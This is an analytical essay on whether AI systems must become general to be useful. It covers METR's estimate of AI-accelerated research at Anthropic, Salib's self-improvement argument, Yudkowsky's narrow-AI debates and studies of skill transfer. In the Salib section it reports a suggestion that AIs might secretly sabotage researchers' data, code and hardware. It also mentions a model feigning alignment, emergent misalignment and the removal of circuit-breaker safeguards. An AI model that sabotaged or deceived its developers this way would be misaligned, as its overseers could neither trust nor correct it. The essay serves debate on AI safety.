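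Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic's researchers was about 2.5 times, and he noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. AI may write longer code for the same job. In an earlier METR experiment, developers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on comparable tasks, and a correction of about that size lowers the estimate to roughly 2. People also use AI to write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, and some of these are barely useful.

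Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, so making researchers more productive speeds up the whole company by a smaller factor. Kwa used a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to convert the 2.8-fold gain for researchers into a 1.8-fold gain in the overall pace. This may explain why Anthropic's official statements were more modest than its code figures. In April 2026 the company wrote that the speedup from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

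Outsiders had reason to be cautious about Anthropic's assessments. METR (2026) found that the company's February case did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. The company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. Surveys of this kind can be badly wrong. In METR's early 2025 experiment, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

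A more independent estimate came on 5 November 2026 from METR, which had spent 11 weeks examining confidential research and performance data from Anthropic and interviewing its staff. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that the benchmark performance of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called that figure uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9 figure.

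If AI accounts for 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to Kwa's 1.8 and compatible with Anthropic's view that AI had not yet doubled its pace. It is far below the average 12-fold gain in their own productivity that employees using the company's best internal model reported in informal polls and interviews, according to The Indian Express. The METR estimate covers one company and relies on Anthropic's version of a benchmark index, but it is probably the best evidence available.

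An acceleration of this size is not an intelligence explosion, which would require the rate of progress to keep rising. METR thought that AI's contribution was growing and, as CNA reports, found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year. But it judged that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

The estimate also gives some idea of how much speed a company would lose by keeping AI out of its research. Anthropic would slow to about 60% of its AI-assisted pace (1/1.7 ≈ 0.59). Developers can physically do this, so premise 3 is not simply false, but they would give up a large advantage, and the loss will grow if AI's contribution keeps growing.

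METR's results came from unreleased internal models. A government that checked only the products on sale could therefore miss where the self-improvement loop was running.

### Might an AI choose not to improve itself?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib describes another possible limit on self-improvement. He applies the usual argument for AI risk to the AI itself. If people should fear a more capable AI because its goals may differ from theirs, an AI should fear a more capable successor for the same reason. Salib uses words such as "fear" as metaphors, and claims only that such systems would act as if they had reasons of this kind.

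Suppose training has rewarded an AI for each paper clip it makes. The AI builds a better AI and copies the same reward into it. The successor gets credit only for its own paper clips, so the two compete for metal, and the original is weaker.

The first AI might try to avoid this by sharing a single reward with its successor. Salib argues that this would not be enough, because an AI can learn a goal that differs from its reward. For example, the first AI may have come to value bending metal into paper clips, because that earned rewards in training. The successor might discover that casting them is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first AI would regard it as a failure.

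Experiments have produced this kind of mismatch. In one that Salib cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

Other routes also have drawbacks for the AI. Exact copies would start with the same goals, but if the AI's goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, each copy is another rival. Faster hardware would change the AI's goals less, but the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would be likely to notice.

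Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the risk in a more capable successor, building one, and aligning it. Salib expects them in that order, from easiest to hardest. Most people can understand the argument for AI risk, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

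But people understand the risk too, and they build more capable AI anyway. Salib attributes this to competition between companies and countries, and thinks AIs might coordinate better because they could show one another their code and there would be very few of them at first. A more basic problem is that an AI that can explain a risk may not act on it. Salib notes that GPT-4 could explain why one AI might threaten another, but a model can do that without having a stable goal that it would protect from its successor.

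The argument also applies only to an AI that decides for itself whether to improve. Salib concedes in a footnote that people might use narrow systems with no awareness of their own situation to improve AI, and he calls this a serious danger. Anthropic's models are not narrow, but there too people decide to train the next model, and Claude helps when they ask. Progress at Anthropic sped up in 2026, but this hardly tests Salib's prediction, because the decision was not Claude's to make.

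An AI that objected to its successor could refuse to help, but its developers could then turn to another model. It could also resist in secret. Salib suggests that AIs might corrupt researchers' data, put bugs in their code or damage their hardware to stop them from building something more powerful. He presents this as a way AIs might save people from superintelligence, but it would also involve a system that had never improved itself deceiving its developers and sabotaging their work.

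## What Yudkowsky has said about narrow AI

Yudkowsky has given several reasons to doubt that limited AI systems will keep people safe, and most have little to do with self-improvement. For instance, his 2012 reply to Karnofsky's tool AI proposal describes several things that could go wrong with a system that only suggests plans, even if it never modifies itself.

### A planner that only makes suggestions

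Karnofsky had sketched a short program that scores every possible action and reports the best one. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky identified four tasks that the sketch did not explain how to do: understanding what the user wants, predicting the effects of an action, finding a good plan without trying every possibility, and explaining the plan to the user.

How a program searches for a plan matters because no program can try every possibility. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. To save time, route-finding software can use a method that guarantees only that its route is at most a known percentage longer than the best one, say 20%. Several routes may qualify, and the details of the method determine which one the driver sees. Similarly, a general planner's plans would depend on both the user's goal and which plans its search method could most easily produce.

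Explaining the plan may be harder still. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of move sequences. Yudkowsky also imagined a planner that recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, when no human can verify that the protein will fold as predicted. This example is weaker now that researchers can compare the prediction with AlphaFold's, and they could always make the protein and test it. The worry is more serious for plans that people cannot first try on a small scale, such as a plan for winning a war.

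If the developers therefore require plans that users can understand, the program needs a way to score possible explanations. Scoring them by how accurate the user's beliefs become can lead to harm, as in an example Yudkowsky took from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is near and unavoidable, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. If the program scores explanations by how good the final outcome is, it may tell the user a falsehood that leads to a good outcome. If it scores them by the user's happiness, an explanation that persuades the user to take drugs could score highly.

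In all of these cases the program acts on the world only by displaying text, which it chooses for its effect on the reader. Yudkowsky argued that nobody had turned the English phrase "just make suggestions" into a specification that a program could safely follow. He did not claim that any particular failure was certain.

The argument in Yudkowsky's 2012 reply applies to a planner that models its user. A program that predicts protein shapes has no model of the scientist reading its output, so it cannot choose an explanation based on how it will affect that scientist. The reply is therefore a good argument against assuming that a general planner is safe because it neither acts nor modifies itself, but a much weaker argument against narrow AI. Yudkowsky did not rule out building such a planner, but he thought the decision should fall to someone who understood how much risk each restriction removes.

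### The pivotal act

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo had a long online debate about what people would need a powerful AI to do. In the best case Yudkowsky could describe, only a few developers would have general AI for the first three months to two years, and they would choose not to scale it up to a lethal level. After that, too many others would have the code. Before then, somebody would have to do something that stopped all of them, which Ngo and Yudkowsky call a pivotal act.

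In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky responds to people who kept asking him why developers don't use AI only for some task X that seems safe. Sometimes, he answers, X takes thinking powerful enough to do great harm, so the system is not "passively safe". More often, doing X does not stop another developer, such as Facebook's AI research group, from destroying the world six months later. A sponge is passively safe, he points out, but building one does not stop Facebook. He calls this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff.

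Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to burn all GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run most AI. He says he does not advocate this, and chose it as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act would take. An AI could do it by designing microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt the chips. But an AI able to design those machines could presumably design ones that kill people. Its builders would have to rely on its design, rather than its weakness, to keep it from killing everyone, much as the operators of a nuclear reactor rely on the reactor's design to prevent a meltdown.

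Yudkowsky would count an AI as a success if it carried out a pivotal act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he did not think anyone was on course to build such an AI.

He also argues that no weak pivotal act exists, meaning that no weak AI could stop every other developer from building a dangerous AI. If people could stop the other developers without advanced AI, they could do it now. They can't, because those developers don't want to be stopped and are roughly as capable. An AI that succeeded would have to do things people could not work out how to do, so it would not be weak. He says that having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments about everything on Twitter would be "cool" but would not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

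This argument has a gap, because people often know exactly how to do something but lack the labour or money to do it. A million copies of an AI no cleverer than a good engineer could take on such a job, such as checking most of the world's important software for security holes. That job would probably not stop a determined AI developer, so it is not a counterexample. But it shows that a task people cannot do today does not necessarily require a dangerously clever system.

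Ngo suggested a different pivotal act, having AI make progress on alignment faster than humans can. He thought that solving an intellectual problem might be safer than pursuing an outcome in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever the programmers call it. He also expected alignment research to require writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail, both of which he considered more dangerous than designing nanomachines.

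### Red cars and blue cars

The pivotal act argument is about how much ability a task needs. *AGI Ruin* separately argues that some abilities bring others with them. According to Yudkowsky, developers cannot build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because whatever works for red cars also works for blue ones.

In the conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky distinguished between lacking an ability and declining to use it. Developers might manage to train a system that can drive a blue car but refuses to. However, a system trained only on red cars would still be able to drive a blue one, because it would have learned the same skill. The distinction matters for safety because a refusal can fail, or someone can remove it.

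The analogy more or less guarantees its conclusion, because paint has no effect on driving. Finding a drug and deceiving a government have much less in common than driving two cars of different colors. Yudkowsky replied to this kind of objection that people underestimate how much two abilities share when they don't know how either one works. Humans prove theorems with brains that evolved to chip stone handaxes and deal with other humans, so he found it plausible that an AI with a deep ability to prove theorems could also make tools and manipulate people.

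Ngo agreed that GPT-3, then a leading language model, had generalised more widely than Hanson's side of the old debate would have predicted. But he thought GPT-3 also supported his own view, because it could do many reasoning tasks without behaving much like an agent. Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as a huge number of memorised shallow patterns, and did not think much could be learned from it about systems that solved problems more deeply.

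Ngo then argued that evolution did very little to optimise human brains for science, and much more to make them good at gaining power over others. He concluded that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky accepted that this was broadly true, but said Ngo would overestimate how much easier it was until he knew what the two abilities had in common. When Ngo suggested discussing that, Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining it to anyone.

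If Yudkowsky is right about the bias, Ngo should lower his estimate of how far a science-only AI could go before it became dangerous. But the bias alone doesn't establish by how much, which is a real weakness in Yudkowsky's case. A small correction would still leave room for a great deal of useful science.

Yudkowsky also conceded that some limited AI systems might be useful without causing catastrophe. If a computer-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, would somehow save the world, he thought there might be a way to survive. Developers could train a "shallow mind" through self-play to memorise an enormous number of proof patterns and search very deeply, without ever understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. He was not sure this would work, but nothing in his view of intelligence ruled it out. He also thought people could probably get some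 answers safely from a system that had trained only on fields like mathematics and had reached the general level of a "village idiot". He was more worried about a system at Einstein's level.

Yudkowsky expected the first alignment method that worked in practice to consist mostly of restrictions on the AI's scope. He roughly estimated that 98% of it would be keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it did not need to think about. The other 2% would be getting it to think about one dangerous topic without coming up with a plan that kills everyone. So he thinks narrowing a system helps, but he doubts that developers can narrow it completely and still get what they need from it.

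By 2025, when Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, chatbots had made the line between narrow and general AI harder to draw. MIRI's *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, one of the book's online supplements, leaves open whether such systems need only a little more scale to become fully general or still lack something important. Another supplement, *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, says the book does not depend on the answer. It argues that if one person is better at one skill and her sister is better at two thousand, it seems silly to insist that they are equals just because intelligence is hard to measure. On this view, the book's argument needs only that AI systems keep getting better at an ever-wider range of skills, and it hardly matters when they first count as general.

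### An AI that knows only medicine

In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, including those of governments and militaries. He said that if he had complete freedom to write the law, he might make a single exception for AI systems trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. These systems could not be trained on text from the internet, and their training would have to end before they started to talk or plan. He said he would drop the exception immediately if it complicated the ban at all.

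AlphaFold would presumably qualify, since it learned from protein data and cannot hold a conversation or make a plan, but a chatbot sold only to hospitals would not.

MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (15 September 2025) explains how developers might go further than AlphaFold. The note's "we" appears to be Soares and Yudkowsky. They imagine that governments have banned frontier AI development except at one international centre, which has orders to stop at the first warning sign. They still advise shutting the centre down, but they admit that they cannot call such a project impossible, and they describe how they would attempt it if forced to.

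They would start with a weak AI that reads medical papers and translates only the medical facts into a special-purpose language. They would then train a second AI on those facts alone. It would learn nothing about human psychology, programming or AI, and ideally would not find out that a wider world existed.

The translation is necessary because scientific papers also contain information about how people think and behave. A paper on a new painkiller may report that some patients felt better after taking a sugar pill and that others left the trial because of nausea. Its authors also argue for their conclusions and answer critics. A system trained on the papers themselves could learn a good deal about humans, even if it was only meant to learn medicine.

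Soares and Yudkowsky argue that even the translated facts would not keep the AI narrow forever. Medical facts are "shadows cast by a larger world", and a system that keeps getting better at reasoning about them will eventually start to infer that world. General intelligence also helps with some medical problems, so training an AI to keep improving at medicine will eventually make it smarter in general. They expect this to happen sooner with some subjects, and their list of the worst includes programming, AI research, human psychology, predicting what individual people will do, and game theory, the mathematics of conflict and cooperation.

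They therefore treat each new ability as a safety burden, some much heavier than others. The project would try to make as much medical progress as possible while adding as little burden as it could. With luck, it might produce cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing before the first warning sign appeared. That is quite a large concession to advocates of narrow AI.

The plan depends on a warning appearing before the system becomes dangerous. However, Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that many alignment problems will not appear while systems are too weak to do harm, including an AI changing its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. This may be why the centre would have to stop at the first warning sign. The language model Claude 3 Opus was already showing signs of this kind routinely in 2024. The centre could not train the sign away and carry on, because developers who try one fix after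 another until a problem disappears may only have selected a system that hides it. The note accuses today's AI companies of working this way.

Soares and Yudkowsky would trust no more than about ten people to run the centre. They understand why outsiders should not simply accept a plan that is safe only if Soares and Yudkowsky's favourite researchers are in charge, and they would prefer that nobody tried it.

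### Three separate claims

These texts contain three claims that people often run together:

1. The task that people need AI to do requires dangerous ability.
2. Ability spreads, so a system that learns one task also becomes able to do others.
3. A developer who keeps its own AI narrow does not stop others from building something broader.

The first two are arguments against the claim that developers can build a capable narrow system safely. The third applies even if they can, since one developer could keep its system perfectly narrow and safe and everyone could still die because of a system another developer built.

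The first claim has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the task is a pivotal act, which someone has to perform only because other developers won't stop, so this version depends on the third claim. In the weak version, the task is something people want for its own sake, such as a cure for cancer, and the question is how general a system must be to find one.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, disputes the weak version. It argues that specialised AI could bring self-driving cars, automated production and cures for most diseases, and that narrow systems working with one another and with people could achieve almost anything. Its main example is AlphaFold, which it says is worth more to humanity than language models. Yudkowsky would not accept "almost anything", but as the medical proposal shows, he and Soares also think narrow systems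 might cure some very serious diseases. The benefits the post lists do not answer the third claim, because none of them would prevent someone else from building a dangerous general AI.

None of the three claims depends on an intelligence explosion. If melting the world's GPUs takes the ability to design dangerous nanomachines, then a system that can melt them is dangerous whether it gained that ability by rewriting itself or because its developers trained it for longer. The second claim is about what ordinary training produces, and the network that learns to drive blue cars by training on red ones may have its weights frozen once training ends. *AGI Ruin* lists self-improvement as one of several ways a system could become dangerous.

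The third claim is based on the ordinary spread of technology. Yudkowsky writes that GPUs are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. An intelligence explosion would fit this picture poorly, because if the leader's system became vastly more capable within days, its rivals would not have two years to catch up.

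An example with made-up numbers shows why one developer's restraint achieves so little. Suppose each of these six developers has a 90% chance of keeping its AI within safe limits, independently of the others. The chance that all six do so is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If only the leader improves, to 100%, this combined chance rises to just 59%. If all six improve to 99%, it rises to 94%.

### Did he say that people won't be motivated?

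The LessWrong commenter who defended narrow AI gave a different version of Yudkowsky's answer, that "we won't be motivated" to keep AI narrow. There seems to be no first-hand source for those words. The comment appeared under another user's summary of Yudkowsky's views, so the phrase is at best a second-hand paraphrase.

The closest passage in Yudkowsky's own writing is the fifth item of *AGI Ruin*, the one about the sponge. The paraphrase matches it fairly well if "we" means humanity as a whole, because Yudkowsky does think that somebody will build a stronger system. If the paraphrase means that any given developer will give in to temptation, it is a different argument, because the fifth item would still apply to a developer who felt no temptation.

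The two readings also suggest different remedies. A company worried that it will give in to temptation could, for example, give an outside board a veto over its new models, but that would not restrain five competitors.

In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky doubted that software naturally develops into tools that advise people. A car adjusts its fuel mix without input from the driver, and trading programs place orders too fast for anyone to approve them. He argued that human advice is usually not worth getting, and that AI programmers were more interested in building self-driving cars than in "just" building Google Maps. This claim about developers' motives concerns whether systems act independently, which a self-driving car can do while still being narrow.

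### Could coordination replace the pivotal act?

The most serious objection to the pivotal-act premise is that governments might stop dangerous AI projects themselves. If they did so through an international agreement, nobody would need an AI powerful enough to stop those projects, and the strong version of the first claim would no longer apply. In the example with six developers, such an agreement could raise all six chances at once.

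For a long time Yudkowsky thought this was hopeless. Years before the *TIME* article, he told the science journalist John Horgan in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he could not see how any law he might reasonably decree would delay AI for very long, since computers were already everywhere. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that in April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but in it he wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard.

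*AGI Ruin* contains a more careful version of this view. Yudkowsky writes that if all the powerful developers held back together, they would only delay the deadline, because improving chips and algorithms would let weaker groups build general AI. He makes one exception, for a world that halts progress in both computer hardware and software.

A year later, in *TIME*, he proposed something close to that exception. He wanted governments to shut down the large computing clusters, track every GPU sold, and limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. They would lower the limit as algorithms improved, and they should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. MIRI now argues directly for a moratorium, and its online resources for the book include a draft treaty. So the objection has more or less become Yudkowsky's own policy. The two positions don't contradict each other,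 because he thinks the world would need a pivotal act if governments fail to agree. But people who quote *AGI Ruin* as proof that only a dangerous AI can stop other dangerous AIs should mention that Yudkowsky has since asked governments to stop them.

In *TIME*, Yudkowsky guessed that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years or more, so an agreement limiting computing power would have to last a long time. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year, the legal limit would have to fall to about a thousandth of its original level after 10 years and about a billionth after 30. Long before 30 years had passed, it would cover ordinary computers, which no government could realistically inspect. At that rate, the limit could work for decades only if governments also slowed research on algorithms, which is much harder to police than a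 building full of chips. The limit would last longer if algorithms improved more slowly.

Yudkowsky has been less pessimistic about the short term. He has said that some leading people in AI, for example at DeepMind and Anthropic, would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world. He was mainly pessimistic about what happens once the technology has spread beyond them.

Some people who want such an agreement also want to keep narrow AI. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes that humanity prevent the development of uncontrollable general AI and superintelligence but build many other forms of AI, and institutions to manage them. If the agreement held, it would largely answer Yudkowsky's third claim. His second claim would remain, because governments would still have to decide which systems were narrow enough, and check again as those systems improved. It is much easier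 for inspectors to measure how much computing power a training run uses than to tell whether a medical AI has begun to reason about the people who run it. That is a practical reason to leave out even the exception for biology, although doing so could mean giving up cures that Yudkowsky and Soares think such a system might find.

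## Whether skill in one field spreads to others

Inspectors would have to check whether a medical AI had begun to reason about people only if ability can spread beyond the field in which developers trained it. Yudkowsky thinks it can, as in his example of the system that learns to drive red cars and can then drive blue ones. Taken to its limit, the idea is that a system pushed far enough in one field becomes general. This covers three kinds of spread, each with its own mechanism:

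- Skill can spread within a field, as from red cars to blue ones. The tasks have the same solution, so learning one is learning the other.
- It can spread to related fields, such as from mathematics to programming. The solutions differ but share some parts, such as splitting a problem into steps and checking each one.
- It can spread to general planning and knowledge of the world. Outside events affect the results in most fields (a drug trial depends on whether patients take their pills), so a system that keeps improving may eventually do better by learning about the outside too.

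The danger Yudkowsky describes depends mostly on planning and knowledge of the world. If a medical AI learns about painkillers and turns out to be good at antibiotics, its skill has spread only within medicine, which is weak evidence that it will learn to plan around its operators.

### Within a field

Much of the recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a language model learned to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, and a program checked its answers. Its score on real analysis, the rigorous theory behind calculus, rose from 0.23 to 0.46, although that subject made up only 6.7% of the training set. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, also rose from 83% to 88%. When the model was trained only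 to imitate examples, it scored about 82% on GSM8K.

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) ran a larger test with Kimi K2.7 Code, a programming model whose weights anyone can download. They gave it 1,700 tasks, such as adding a feature to an existing program. The reward was the share of requested checks the result passed, but on tasks that changed an existing program, the reward was zero if the model broke anything that had worked before.

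The model improved on all six outside benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, whose format matches the training tasks, its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8%. On DeepSWE, which requires larger features, it rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. On SWE-Marathon, which requires complete systems and allows up to ten hours for some of them, the model completed 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1, though none of its training tasks were that long.

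Twenty tasks is a small sample, and all three researchers work for Surge AI, the company that built the training tasks. But they checked that no training task overlapped with a benchmark task, and the improvement was statistically significant when they pooled the results. The comparison to going from driving red cars to driving blue cars fairly describes how skill spreads in programming, at least for a model that could already program well.

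### From mathematics to programming

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested whether training in one field helps in others. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model that had learned from general text but had little practice as an assistant. One copy got reinforcement learning on 5,000 competition maths problems, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another copy got 5,000 ordinary chat requests, and a second model scored its replies by how much people would probably like them. The table gives scores in percent:

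| Test | Before | After maths training | After chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Maths training raised the programming score by 24 points, although the maths problems contained almost no programming. It did not improve the science score, and it raised the conversation score by less than half as much as chat training did. The science result is weak evidence either way, because the test has only 198 questions and the 5.6-point difference between the two trained models amounts to 11 questions.

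This result supports Yudkowsky less strongly than it first seems to. Chat training improved maths and programming about as much as maths training did, so it is hard to argue that the model became a better programmer because it had become a better mathematician. More likely, the original model already had much of this ability, and either kind of training made it use that ability more reliably. Yin and colleagues also found that most of the gains in maths and code were in place after only 1,000 prompts, which supports this explanation because 1,000 prompts is very little from which to learn programming.

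Mehta and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Yue and others that reinforcement learning often just makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already find if it tried many times. Yin and colleagues have some evidence that training does more than this. They let the models try each of 90 hard competition problems up to 32 times, and the trained models still solved more than the original. An error analysis of MATH500 also found that the trained models reasoned better and didn't just format their answers correctly. So training probably adds some skill, but it is unclear how much of the 24-point gain in programming is new skill.

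Skill also seems to spread more from maths to programming than the other way. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models learned to pick the best of several candidate answers. Practice on maths answers also made a model better at choosing between programs, while practice on programs barely helped with maths. *ROSS* (2026) retrains a model on selected parts of its own earlier attempts. A maths-trained model there improved on every code and instruction-following test, while a code-trained model lost 1.8 points on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American maths competition, and gained 1.6 on the 2026 edition. Each edition has 30 problems, so both changes could be chance.

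If skill spread only because two fields had parts in common, it should spread about equally in both directions. Feedback quality is one possible explanation for the difference. A checker can usually determine whether a maths answer is right, but a program with a bug may still pass a short list of tests, so the model learns less from the result.

Imitation is a less reliable way to spread skill. When Yin and colleagues trained their model to copy 5,000 worked maths solutions, its maths score fell to 65.8% and its programming score rose only to 62.2%. But *ROSS* also reports that a model trained to imitate its own successful maths attempts in full improved more on code than one trained with the paper's selective method. Perhaps a model gains more from practising its own solutions than from copying someone else's.

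All these models had been trained on large amounts of both mathematics and code before the experiments. The results therefore show that training in one field can strengthen abilities a model already has in another, but not that a model trained without any code would learn to program from training on maths.

### Inferring facts that nobody stated

Whether skill spreads to knowledge of the world matters even if developers remove every dangerous document from the training data, because a model might work out the missing facts from the rest. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reported an early test of this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models at the time.

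In one of their five tasks, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples) to predict distances and directions between known cities and an unknown place such as "City 50337". Each example gave one measurement, such as a distance of 16,900 km from Sydney, and no single example revealed that City 50337 was Paris. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the unknown place and added noise to the distances, so that the model could not match them with figures it had memorised.

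After training on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities, the model gave the right name 56% of the time. It could also answer questions about the city's country and its food. It did this without writing out any reasoning and with none of the examples in its prompt. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt, without this training, the model essentially failed. In another task, models predicted the outputs of unnamed mathematical functions, and many could then write a correct definition of a simple function such as *x* + 14.

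The proposed mechanism is compression. Training rewards better predictions, and a model that represents City 50337 as Paris can predict thousands of distances without having to memorise each one. Similarly, a system that learned only from medical results might predict them better by representing the doctors and patients involved.

However, Treutlein and colleagues kept the answer out of the fine-tuning examples, but it was still in the much larger body of text on which OpenAI first trained GPT-3.5. The model therefore connected a new label to a city already covered in its training. A model trained without any text about Paris might have worked out roughly where the city was, but it could hardly have worked out what people eat there.

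The authors also called the ability unreliable. They thought models of the time were unlikely to show it in safety-relevant situations, which would require far more complex inferences. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two. Both models are now old, and stronger ones may well infer more.

### Removing the facts from the start

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a real test of censored training. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), leaving out documents related to biological weapons. A program flagged any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". The strictest version dropped every flagged document, about one in twelve of the total. A milder version used a second program to keep harmless flagged documents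 in the last stage of training.

The researchers tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. On the version of the test that was hardest to pass by clever guessing, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop. Their training data included plenty of other science, but they did not reconstruct the missing facts from it well enough to pass.

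O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of a forbidden topic. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models gained none of the missing knowledge from it. This fits Yudkowsky's distinction between a system that lacks an ability and one that has it but does not use it.

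The filter removed facts, but the filtered models still did well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped defend against this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and access to the passages. A filtered model with a search engine could therefore regain much of what its developers had left out, if the information was easy to find.

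This is fairly good evidence that a small model does not automatically learn a whole field from neighbouring ones, but much weaker evidence about powerful systems. The researchers stopped training once their unfiltered model got half the questions right on a four-way multiple-choice test, where guessing would score 25%. They did not test whether a model could plan an experiment or learn from its results. *Connecting the Dots* also suggests that larger models may be better at inferring what is missing, so a filter that works on a weak model may not work on a strong one.

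Planning would be harder to filter out than facts about viruses. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge that appears in only a few documents, but poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness. Human writing is full of plans, from recipes to court reports. MIRI's idea of training a medical AI only on translated facts would remove plans more thoroughly than deleting the worst papers.

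### Habits of work

Some evidence suggests that training spreads a way of working as well as knowledge of a subject. Mehta and colleagues compared their programming model's behavior before and after training. Before training, the typical failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the checks for the new feature. In the attempts the researchers read, the model had often lost track of a requirement, tested only the cases its program already handled, broken something else, or relied on an assumption it had not checked. The trained model avoided these mistakes on tasks it had newly learned to solve, and usually took fewer steps. Since the model already had most of the knowledge it needed, the researchers concluded that it had learned "a way of finishing work".

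Habits such as keeping track of requirements and checking its own work will make a model better at almost any long project, including a harmful one. The same group had earlier trained a model on long office tasks that involved no software engineering, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The gain is modest, but it is closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind than the maths results are. Again, the model was a language model that already had broad abilities before this training.

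### Conduct can spread without skill

In 2025, Betley and colleagues described a result they named "emergent misalignment". They fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then sometimes gave malicious advice or praised AI domination in conversations unrelated to code. This is evidence that narrow training has broad effects, but the effects were on conduct rather than skill. The training made the models more likely to write malicious advice, which they could presumably have written before, but it did not teach them chemistry or make them better at planning.

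Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, with much worse answers to some questions than to others. They could partly predict which questions would go badly from the internal activity those questions produced in the model before the narrow fine-tuning, which suggests that the training draws on tendencies the model already has. They also varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere, but found no strong examples of this.

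The result means that developers who fine-tune a general model to make a narrow product may also change its behaviour on subjects they never thought to test. A network trained only to play chess doesn't carry this risk, because it has no conversational behaviour to change.

### Systems that stayed narrow

Chess engines, AlphaFold and the best weather models are good evidence that a system can become extremely capable in one field without becoming general. AlphaZero's chess network was superhuman at chess but could not play Go, and weather models have not learned unrelated subjects such as law.

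Learning about anything other than chess would have done little to improve AlphaZero's play. It played against itself, so knowing that human opponents get tired would not have helped it win, and its network's inputs and outputs were limited to chess. More training would have made such a network better at chess, but there is no reason to think it would ever have led the network to learn about the people who owned the computer.

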